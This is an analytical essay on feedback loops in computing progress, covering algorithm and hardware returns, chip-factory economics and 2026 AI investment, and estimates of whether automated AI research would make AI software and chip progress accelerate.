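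To compare software with hardware, researchers convert rating gains into equivalent increases in machine speed, and the result depends heavily on the conversion rate. At 60 points per doubling of speed, Rybka's 210 points are equivalent to a machine 11 times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a rate for the newer program Stockfish that works out at 99 points per doubling, at which the same 210 points would be equivalent to a machine only 4.3 times as fast. Researchers who use a fixed rate also assume that better software is equivalent to the same speedup on every machine, so their figures cannot show whether software and hardware improvements reinforce each other.

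A comparison of two Go programs comes closer to a test. In 2008, researchers gave the strong program MoGo 64 simulated games per move and the weaker FatMan 1,024, which made them about equal. They then repeatedly doubled both numbers. Grace reports that both programs gained about 100 points per doubling, with the gains shrinking as the programs got stronger. If the two kept pace exactly, MoGo's better software was worth 16 times as many simulations at every level, so the software and hardware gains simply multiplied.

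### Why larger problems favour better algorithms

Whether gains multiply can depend on what a researcher measures. A simple way to sort a list of n items compares every item with every other and takes about n² steps, while merge sort takes about n log₂ n. The table shows how the longest list each method can sort in a fixed time grows when the computer becomes a hundred times as fast.

| Steps available | Simple method | Merge sort |
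|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 items | 63,000 items |
| 100 million | 10,000 items | 4.5 million items |

The faster computer alone lets people sort lists 10 times as long in the same time, and the better method alone lets them sort lists 63 times as long. Together they allow lists 4,500 times as long, well above the product of 630. For a fixed list of 1,000 items, each change makes sorting about 100 times as fast, and both together make it 10,000 times as fast, which is exactly the product. New hardware therefore increases the gain from a better method only for people who use it to tackle larger problems. The Transformer's growing advantage over older networks follows the same pattern.

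If computers double in speed every two years, the longest list that the simple method can sort doubles every four years. With merge sort, it takes two years or slightly longer to double. Switching to merge sort therefore nearly doubles the growth rate once, and growth is then steady again.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for improvements of this kind. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly, and counted an improvement whenever a new algorithm's number of steps grew more slowly with n. On average, a family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year.

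| Size of problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| A million items | 15% | 30% |
| A billion items | 28% | 43% |

Every algorithm family had access to the same computers, yet half hardly improved. Hardware growth is therefore not enough to produce better algorithms. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families had already reached the mathematical optimum, some had attracted little attention, and others remained too hard to improve.

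The study leaves out approximate methods and constant-factor improvements such as FlashAttention's. It also includes some theoretical gains that programmers have never found practical, such as methods for multiplying matrices that need fewer steps only when the matrices are extremely large.

### Did bursts follow new hardware?

Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with large, infrequent steps in algorithms. Grace found that progress was relatively smooth on the scale of years in most of the six fields she studied, which range from factoring large numbers to physics simulations. Both can be right, because averaging hides the steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the steadiness of progress in solvers partly to a benchmark that combines many problems of different difficulty. It adds that the head of Gurobi designed this benchmark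 and had a reason to show large gains.

Better algorithms can greatly speed up the solution of a single problem. One satisfiability problem in Grace's collection took 311 seconds with a solver from 1994 and 0.02 seconds with one from 1996, about 15,000 times as fast. Although a researcher had picked the example to illustrate progress, two years of better chips would have made it only about twice as fast. The speedup came from a solver that used its dead ends to narrow the rest of the search. Rybka's jump in 2008 also appeared on unchanged hardware.

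Stockfish made a similar jump in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Hardware may have contributed indirectly, since graphics processors had made neural networks worth studying. Erdil and colleagues date the jump but don't trace it back to graphics processors.

Two episodes in linear programming fit the idea of reopened gains better. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a review by Bixby found that more computing power between 1985 and 1995 let programmers use more advanced algorithms and solve larger models. The second episode is still under way. In 2020, no leading solver used graphics processors, which work best on dense blocks of numbers, while most of the numbers in a typical linear program are zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes continuing progress on linear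 programs to more effective use of these processors. The survey gives no figure for the gains, but if they are large, new hardware will have restarted progress in a field whose algorithms had barely improved since 2004.

Most individual problems follow a sequence that Koch and colleagues describe for integer programming. A better algorithm nearly always makes the first solution possible. Algorithms and hardware then reduce the solving time until the problem counts as easy, and after that nearly all gains come from hardware. Grace's competition results for satisfiability between 2007 and 2011 show the same decline in gains as problems get easier. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds took 24 percent less time each year, while those that had taken less than a second improved by 9 percent a year. A field can keep improving because its users move on to harder problems, and faster machines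 make more of those worth attempting.

Over the longer run, the timing gives little support to the idea that faster hardware was the main trigger for better algorithms. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known by then. That share fell in later decades, even though computers kept getting faster.

### Returns to research effort

So far the comparisons ignore how much work went into the software. Erdil and colleagues add it to the growth equation for a single loop:

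(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input, and θ sets the overall pace. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when the input rises. The return to research is r = λ/β. If the input keeps growing exponentially, each doubling eventually brings r doublings of efficiency. In the growth model for AI, once AI does all the research, software accelerates on fixed hardware only if r is above 1.

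| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return r, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Not steady | 0.8 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |

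Some central estimates are above 1 and others are below it, and only the range for satisfiability is entirely above 1. The satisfiability estimate also has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues combined a hardware doubling time of two years with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But Fichte and colleagues had counted solved problems and did not measure a doubling time for software.

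The first four rows each depend on a single overall rate of progress and the number of authors who published on the subject. Chess has the best data, with 255 points, and its estimate depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent a year, by the growth of its research input, 23 percent, gives a return of 2.4. A full statistical fit, which allows for the jump in 2020, gives 0.8, so simple division was about three times too high.

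Growing hardware can inflate such estimates in another way, because faster computers let researchers test more ideas. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of people leaves this help out. The next table applies the same correction as for chip research, with λ set to 1 and two illustrative values of the spillover φ. It divides the growth in efficiency by the sum of the growth in authors and φ times the growth in computing. Growth rates are logarithmic, so 69 percent a year means one doubling a year.

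| Field | Efficiency | Authors | Computing | Return if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 35% | 8% | 35% | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 11% | 7% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Computer vision | 92% | 64% | 144% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The vision row is especially rough because its figure for computing is Forethought's estimate of recent growth in all AI computation. Still, a moderate spillover is enough to lower returns from above 1 to below 1 in two of the three fields. The lower returns are what the same researchers would achieve if their computers stopped improving, which is the case that matters for a software loop on fixed hardware.

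Errors in counting researchers can push the estimate in the opposite direction. The number of specialists in a young field often grows much faster than the wider group whose ideas they use, and counting only the specialists then makes the return look too low. The chess estimate has a different problem because its research input is the number of tests per day on the network that developers use to try out changes to Stockfish, which reflects computing power more than programmers. The input therefore already includes part of hardware's contribution, and the estimate leaves out the programmers' work.

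Economists have nevertheless built such figures into larger models. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, starts from a software return of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the parameter it derives from this. If computing grew twice as fast as the research input behind that figure, as it roughly did in linear programming and vision, a spillover of only 0.125 would reduce the true return to 1.

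## How sales pay for the next generation of chips

For most of the history of computing, much of the money to develop and manufacture faster computers came from selling the previous generation. A better chip makes new programs practical, people buy computers to run them, and chip makers spend part of the revenue on the next manufacturing process and a factory to use it. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, trace this cycle from a few military and space projects to more than two billion personal computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories in the decade before they wrote.

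This loop works even if people do all the research. Chip makers could pay for 18 times as much research in the 2010s as in the early 1970s largely because they sold so many more chips. The loop therefore produced some of the growth in research effort, which the equation for a single technology treats as an outside input.

### Personal computers and heavier software

New software often gave people who already owned a computer a reason to buy another. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more quickly than hardware was getting faster, a remark now known as Wirth's law. New versions of a program usually did more than the old ones, but they also used the processor and memory more wastefully, so they ran badly on old machines.

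Thompson and Spanuth estimated that general-purpose processors improved by 48 percent a year at the peak and by 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If software becomes more demanding as fast as processors improve, a four-year-old computer runs new programs at about a fifth of the speed of a new one when the rate is 48 percent, and at about three quarters when it is 8 percent. At the slower rate, owners can put off buying a new computer, and many did. In 2016, Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four.

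Under Wirth's law, chip sales can grow much faster than the benefit to users, because software uses up the extra speed they pay for. This waste also adds to the backlog of improvements that programmers can make later, as in the matrix multiplication example.

Producing the next chip depends on coordination among suppliers as well as customer demand. A new manufacturing process needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at the same time, and the companies that supply them have to start work years before they can sell anything. The historian Christophe Lécuyer has described how Intel used Moore's law to coordinate its suppliers. If everyone expects twice as many transistors in two years, a lens maker knows how precise its lenses must be and when a customer will want them. Customers plan around the same timetable and, according to the law and economics think tank ICLE (2026),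 expect each new process to bring measurable gains on schedule.

Moore's law was partly a plan, so the trend's steadiness is weaker evidence about the technology itself. A company that could have moved faster gained little by being ready before its suppliers.

### The rising cost of a factory

The loop can continue only if revenue keeps up with the cost of the next generation. The table shows rough costs for a new chip factory.

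| Year | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Less than $5 million | Intel's first factory |
| 2000 | About $2 billion | Spencer's forecast from the 1990s |
| 2017 | About $7 billion | Industry estimate cited by Thompson and Spanuth |
| 2026 | $10–20 billion | ICLE |

From 1970 to 2000, the cost of a chip factory doubled about every three and a half years. This roughly fits Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, under which the cost doubles every four years. Growth has since slowed. Thompson and Spanuth put it at 11 percent a year for the 25 years before they wrote, or one doubling every 6.6 years. At that rate, the $7 billion factory of 2017 would cost about $18 billion in 2026, near the top of ICLE's range. A single lithography machine of the newest type can cost more than $400 million.

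Even this slower growth outpaced sales. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that fixed costs, including the cost of developing each process, rose by 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew by 5 percent. Fixed costs therefore doubled relative to the market about every nine years.

The industry coped with rising costs by consolidating. Between 2002 and 2016, the number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to four. If the companies had divided the market equally, each survivor's share would have grown by about 14 percent a year, enough to cover the rising costs. GlobalFoundries then stopped competing at the leading edge, which left Intel, TSMC and Samsung. But consolidation can only go so far, since going from four manufacturers to one can at most quadruple a company's share.

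Many companies also stopped running factories and now only design chips, which manufacturers such as TSMC produce. ICLE explains this division of labour as a response to Rock's law, because one expensive factory can serve many designers.

Thompson and Spanuth extended the trends and found that by some date between 2026 and 2032, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer. One new factory for each process would then cost as much as the whole industry earned in a year. They did not expect this to happen, but used the calculation to argue that manufacturers would soon have to introduce new processes much more slowly.

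### How the cycle can reverse

A slowdown can also reinforce itself. When processors improve less, people keep their computers for longer, sales grow more slowly, and the next manufacturing process becomes harder to pay for. Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips, which do fewer kinds of work but do them faster, make this worse by taking buyers away from general processors.

A specialised chip has to recover its design costs from fewer customers than a general processor does, and general processors keep catching up with it. If the specialised chip starts out twice as fast, general processors match its speed in less than two years when they improve by 48 percent a year, and in nine years when they improve by 8 percent a year. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a company would have to build before specialisation paid off.

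| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | If general processors improve by 48% a year | If they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| Twice | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

As general processors improve more slowly, specialised chips become worthwhile for more buyers. When those buyers switch, general processors lose sales that would have funded their development, so they improve even more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth expected some work, such as deep learning, to move into a fast lane of specialised chips, while databases and small scientific projects stayed in a slow lane of general processors.

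Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the cycle will perpetuate itself, but their argument has the same gap as Good's. Loop strength applies to losses as well as gains. With a loop strength of 0.5, an initial loss of 1 percent never grows beyond 2 percent. Losses would grow without limit only if the loop strength were at least 1, and Thompson and Spanuth do not estimate the loop strength.

### A specialised chip with a market of its own

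Video game players had already paid for the development of graphics processors when researchers began to train neural networks on them, so these chips escaped the problem of small markets. AI then became a much larger market. According to the investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion in its third quarter, including $60.1 billion from large cloud companies. Two such quarters bring in more than Intel spent on research and factories in ten years. If each chip and the equipment around it cost $50,000, one quarter's sales would be about two million chips, twice the highest number in the table.

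Much of this money also helps develop smaller transistors. Thompson and Spanuth assume in their own model that general and specialised chips can use the same leading-edge processes. A buyer who switches from Intel's processors to Nvidia's chips stops paying for Intel's designs but still helps pay for advanced factories. According to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026), the boom has also brought customers back to general processors, because AI agents need them too.

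The prediction that some chip categories will grow quickly and others slowly looks better, at least for sales. Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports the latest forecasts from the industry body World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). WSTS expects 2026 revenue to rise 345 percent for memory and 55 percent for logic chips (which include graphics processors), but only 20 percent for analogue chips and 0.6 percent for sensors.

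The new loop also depends on buyers who will pay more. In the PC era, each generation made transistors cheaper, which attracted people who could not afford the previous one. Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost of a transistor had been roughly flat for years and now rises with TSMC's newest processes, N2 and A16. Companies that need the highest speed or the lowest power use still want these processes, but makers of cheap devices have little reason to switch.

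### Money ahead of silicon in 2026

In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast that the chip market would approach $1 trillion the following year. A year later, EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reported a forecast of $1.80 trillion for 2026 and $2.60 trillion for 2027. Sales in 2025 were about $0.80 trillion, so under the later forecast they would more than double in 2026.

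Factories have therefore become cheaper relative to the industry's revenue. A $7 billion factory cost about 2 percent of that revenue in 2016, while a $20 billion factory costs about 1 percent of the revenue expected in 2026. Sales grew much faster than Thompson and Spanuth assumed, so the trends they extended no longer hold, at least for now.

However, revenue has grown faster than output. The next table compares four steps of the loop in the third quarter of 2026. *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (ПРАЙМ, 2026) gives the figure for chip sales, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the one for data-centre owners. The figures for equipment sales (SEMI, 2026) and for the area of the silicon wafers from which factories make chips (SEMI, 2026) come from the industry association SEMI.

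| Step | Amount | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales (September only) | $172.6 billion | 147% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Over $210 billion | 84% |
| Sales of chip-making equipment | $48.8 billion | 45% |
| Silicon wafers shipped | 3,756 million square inches | 13% |

Wafer area is an imperfect measure of output, because newer chips do more calculation per square inch. But the gap between 147 and 13 percent is too large for better chips alone to explain, and much of it comes from the price of memory. By WSTS's figures, memory accounts for 79 percent of the sales increase expected in 2026. In April, Gartner (2026), a research firm, expected memory revenue to rise 2.9-fold. It also expected prices to rise 2.25-fold for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and 3.3-fold for flash memory, with no real relief until late 2027. These forecasts imply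 the quantity of memory sold would grow by at most 30 percent.

High prices pay for new capacity, but slowly. In August, Gartner forecast that DRAM revenue would rise by 247 percent in 2026 (IT-Online, *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year*, 2026). In July, SEMI (2026) expected sales of equipment for making DRAM to rise by only 39 percent. Across the whole industry, chip sales grew much faster than equipment spending, which fell from about 17 percent of sales in 2025 to 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

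The companies that buy AI chips face delays as well. Fitzgerald puts the four largest buyers' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. The chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity, which are paid for from the same budgets. Báo Mới adds that stricter rules for data centres, which have become more likely since the American elections in November, could slow construction.

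### How fast the stock of AI chips can grow

A better design helps AI developers only once they have enough of the new chips. In a footnote, Forethought roughly estimates the growth of the total chip stock from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had doubled about every twelve months. If output doubles every year, each year's production roughly equals that of all earlier years combined. For example, if past output was 1, 2, 4 and 8, the total is 15 and the next year adds 16. Manufacturers can therefore make as many new chips as there are old ones in about a year. This estimate is too optimistic if revenue has risen partly because of higher prices.

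With steady exponential growth, making as many chips as already exist always takes one doubling time of production. If the output of AI chips grew only as fast as wafer area, at 13 percent a year, this would take five and a half years. AI chips have grown faster partly by taking a larger share of the industry's output. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated that AI data centres would account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030. Even a rise to 100 percent would multiply AI's revenue in a fixed market by only 2.7, so this source of growth has a ceiling. The ceiling is probably higher when measured in silicon area, because AI chips cost more per square inch than most others. Beyond that ceiling, growth has to come from better chips or more factories.

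### Building for demand that has not arrived

Suppose a new factory starts delivering chips three years after the decision to build it, and demand doubles every year. To meet demand when the factory opens, the manufacturer has to plan for eight times present demand. A factory planned for present demand would supply only an eighth of what customers want. But if the manufacturer builds the larger factory and demand stays at its present level, seven eighths of the capacity will be idle.

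Manufacturers have good reason to be careful. ICLE warns that a company that misjudges the market can end up with an expensive, idle plant. Long-term contracts, mainly for graphics processors and memory, move some of this risk to the buyers. Báo Mới reports that many people in the industry credit such contracts with keeping the market stable.

The delay also affects how the three loops of AI development interact. If each turn of the software loop takes three months, twelve turns can be completed while one factory is being built. If each gain were 80 percent as large as the last, those twelve turns would achieve 93 percent of the improvement possible on existing chips. Software progress could then nearly stop before the new factory delivered the chips needed for it to resume.

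The supply of chips would still grow in the meantime, because factories that companies had already started would open and manufacturers could upgrade existing ones. But companies decided to build those factories based on what they expected before the software improved. A sudden advance in AI can raise chip prices immediately but affects the number of factories only years later.

This delay keeps even a strong production loop slow. With a loop strength of 2 and a delay of three years, Burtsev's formula limits the growth of an extra gain to 26 percent a year. AI and robots could speed up the loop by shortening construction, but people still build the factories.

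### Revenue and expectations

Chip makers can spend their revenue on the next generation no matter where their customers got the money, but the source affects whether the loop can sustain its own growth. It can if AI services earn enough to pay for the next chips. Money from investors who expect profits later is an outside input, like the growing research staff in the example of company-funded chip progress.

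In 2026, the mix of funding is shifting towards investors. In the first nine months, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had invested $257.4 billion and taken in $401.7 billion. Investment rose by $239 billion and cash income by $96 billion, enough to cover only 40 percent of the increase. Most of the rest came from money the companies could previously save or return to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

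Even the cash from operations is only partly AI revenue, since much of it comes from advertising and other older businesses. A profitable company can support a new product this way for years, whether or not the product pays for itself.

By the third quarter, three of the four companies had lost this cushion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre owners to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). On that estimate, income from all their businesses would cover about 86 percent of the spending, and lenders or shareholders would have to provide the rest.

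Revenue from computing services is also growing quickly. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue was $46 billion, 39 percent more than a year earlier, and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent. Both figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. A data centre earns revenue over several years, so falling short of spending during rapid construction is normal and doesn't prove that the investment is unsound. It is uncertain whether revenue will keep growing once the new capacity is running.

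Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. All three sell AI chips, so if Meta spends the proceeds on their products, they will have helped finance their own sales. Their revenue would look like demand from AI users, even though part of it depended on the chip makers' own backing.

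## AI development as the current test

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use some of their chips to develop better AI, with AI agents writing code and running experiments. The software loop is therefore already running while the stock of chips grows. Whether that loop accelerates depends on how much each better model adds to research, which economists have only recently begun to estimate.

### The odds of acceleration

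In a 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how likely each of the three loops is to accelerate once AI and robots do all the work in it. They set aside regulation, conflict and other obstacles people might create.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it | Room before physical limits (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
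| Software | 50% | | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 5 |

All five percentages are judgements. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains the first three only qualitatively. For software, it relies partly on the returns estimated by Erdil and colleagues, and partly on an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that each doubling of research labour brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The range around that estimate is 0.4 to 3.6, which extends well to either side of the threshold of 1.

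The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Better robot designs would raise output further, while scarce raw materials would lower it.

The percentages also imply at most a 10 percent chance that the software and chip technology loops are each too weak to accelerate alone but strong enough together. A loop that accelerates alone also accelerates with help, so the 75 percent for the two together includes the 65 percent for chip technology alone. The other 10 points cover every case in which the pair accelerates but chip technology alone would not, including those in which software needs no help. The same subtraction gives at most 10 percent for three loops that are all too weak alone but strong enough together.

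The 65 percent figure for chip technology relies on an estimate that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. This equals a βH of 0.2, the value Davidson and colleagues use in their 2026 model. Bloom and colleagues' record of transistor density implies the same value. The agreement adds little confidence, because Davidson co-wrote both the 2026 paper and the one that gives the 65 percent figure, and all such estimates draw on the history of one industry. They should count as a single piece of evidence unless someone shows that the underlying data differ.

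Those five doublings also came from doubling every input, including laboratories and test equipment, while AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking accounts for a fifth of the effect, doubling it alone doubles computation per dollar only once, which is the borderline between compounding and leveling off. If βH is 0.4, as the recent slowdown in density suggests, thinking would have to account for two fifths of the effect to reach that borderline.

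The estimates of physical limits are even rougher. For software, the authors suppose that developers first match a top human expert with a training run of 10^29 operations. They estimate that human learning takes about 10^24, which leaves five orders of magnitude of possible efficiency gains before software matches the brain, and they guess that another seven are possible beyond that. (The paper's summary gives a total of 13 instead of 12, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.) Chips could improve by two orders of magnitude with the current kind of technology, and by six if engineers approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation needs. Production could grow by five orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by another nine with all the energy of the sun.

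Even if the limits on AI progress are distant, progress won't necessarily accelerate before reaching them. At the recent pace of a threefold improvement a year, software would take 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Some researchers think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so. They compare chip production to the reproduction of fruit flies, whose numbers can double in about a day, though they acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

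One paper describes three scenarios as fairly plausible, without giving odds for them. In the gradual one, better software and chips are not enough to accelerate growth. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as AI and robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles within months or less.

In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. By the paper's conversion, this equals one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Later, better chips and more factories start a second acceleration, which is slow at first. Reopened gains play their largest role in this scenario because software has already slowed when the new hardware arrives.

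In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then speeds up chip development and factory construction, so the chip technology and production loops start before anyone notices the software loop slowing. The rapid scenario requires both speedups. If a new factory still took three years to build, even a very large software gain could lead to the bumpy scenario.

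### How much each new model has to help

These odds apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close today's software loop is to accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Their condition for acceleration can be written as

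r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, as in the estimates by Erdil and colleagues. The uplift, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. With that value, the loop accelerates if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic would meet this condition if its research became 15 percent more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

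One estimate of the actual uplift compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points on a logarithmic scale is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

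At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, a gain of 16 points corresponds to about a 12-fold increase. With a return of 1, the loop accelerates only if research effort also grows more than about 12-fold over those 16 points. The staff reported a factor of four, so the loop was too weak to accelerate on average over the period.

### Testing the return to research

The return depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and Cunningham and colleagues list several competing estimates. The next table shows the result of their formula for each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

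| Annual improvement in algorithms | Return r | Uplift needed per point | Total uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% | almost 800-fold |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (including work after initial training) | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate, also including that work) | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

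With the 10-fold estimate, the threshold falls below the 9 percent uplift, and the same model would imply that the loop is already accelerating. With most of the other estimates, the uplift is well short of the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on an input for which researchers' estimates differ widely.

The index's growth casts some doubt on the 10-fold estimate. Researchers were testing Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so Anthropic's models gained the 16 points in at most 17 months. That is at least 11 points a year, and at most 16 if the gap was a year or longer. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with 3-fold algorithmic progress, this growth implies 16 to 18 points a year; combined with 10-fold progress, it implies 24 or 25. The 10-fold estimate fits only if training computation has recently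 grown much more slowly, which is possible because little information about it has come out since 2024.

Gaining the same number of index points each year would mean steady exponential growth in ability, because the calibration treats ability as the exponential of the index. If growth were accelerating, the yearly gain would rise. Two models from one company can't show such a rise, and a rise could come from more chips and more staff anyway, as Burtsev warns.

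The assumption that research effort triples each year is easier to defend, at least for the years before coding agents became common. Each year, staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold. If people make up a third of research costs and computing the rest, research effort grew 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year.

Agents may have changed this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less. If research effort now grows faster than threefold while algorithms still improve at their old pace, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

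### Testing the uplift

The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from the impressions of Anthropic's staff and concerns Mythos Preview, while the index score is for Opus 4.8. It also measures only help with people's work, and research needs computing power too. The table compares it with other figures collected in the paper, all divided by the same 16 points.

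| Measure | Increase | Increase per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity reported by Anthropic's staff | 4-fold | 9% |
| The same, if people's work is a third of research | 1.6-fold | 3% |
| Productivity reported by technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2–4% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8-fold | 13% |

None of these figures reaches 15 percent. The highest is based on lines of code, which can increase even if research doesn't improve. It also covers a longer period, in which the index probably rose by more than 16 points.

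However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent uplift would be 15 percent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift has in fact been increasing. Their calculation also stops at Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 went much further than that model in Prime Intellect's training contest.

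Spending on AI labour offers another way to estimate the uplift. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in an input raises research effort by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of spending. Older data on the trade-off between a better model and more running time suggest that one extra index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. The uplift per point is therefore 15 to 30 percent multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI workers.

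To reach the threshold on this basis, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI workers. At the lower end of the range, even the whole budget would fall just short. Even the 9 percent estimate would require 29 to 58 percent of the budget, and Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low. The trade-off figures are outdated and come from separate studies, but they are another reason to doubt the fourfold uplift. They also show how a fully automated laboratory could fail to accelerate, since it would still need much of its budget for experiments.

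Two of the paper's nine authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also covers only the software loop, leaving out the extra chips that AI revenue pays for. Including those chips could only strengthen the feedback, though that effect would be slower.

Within software, two kinds of progress can also make further gains possible in each other. Better training methods produce more capable AI, which can find cheaper ways to run a model. Lower running costs then allow more AI workers to improve the training methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that this interaction could push a software loop over the threshold even if training research alone fell short. They think the interaction is currently weak because METR's agents gained much less from extra spending on the NanoGPT speedrun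 than people did.

### Whether experiments hold back the loop

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers might have too few chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a mix of labour and computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and computing stays fixed, if both start with equal weight.

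| Labour, compared with the start | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

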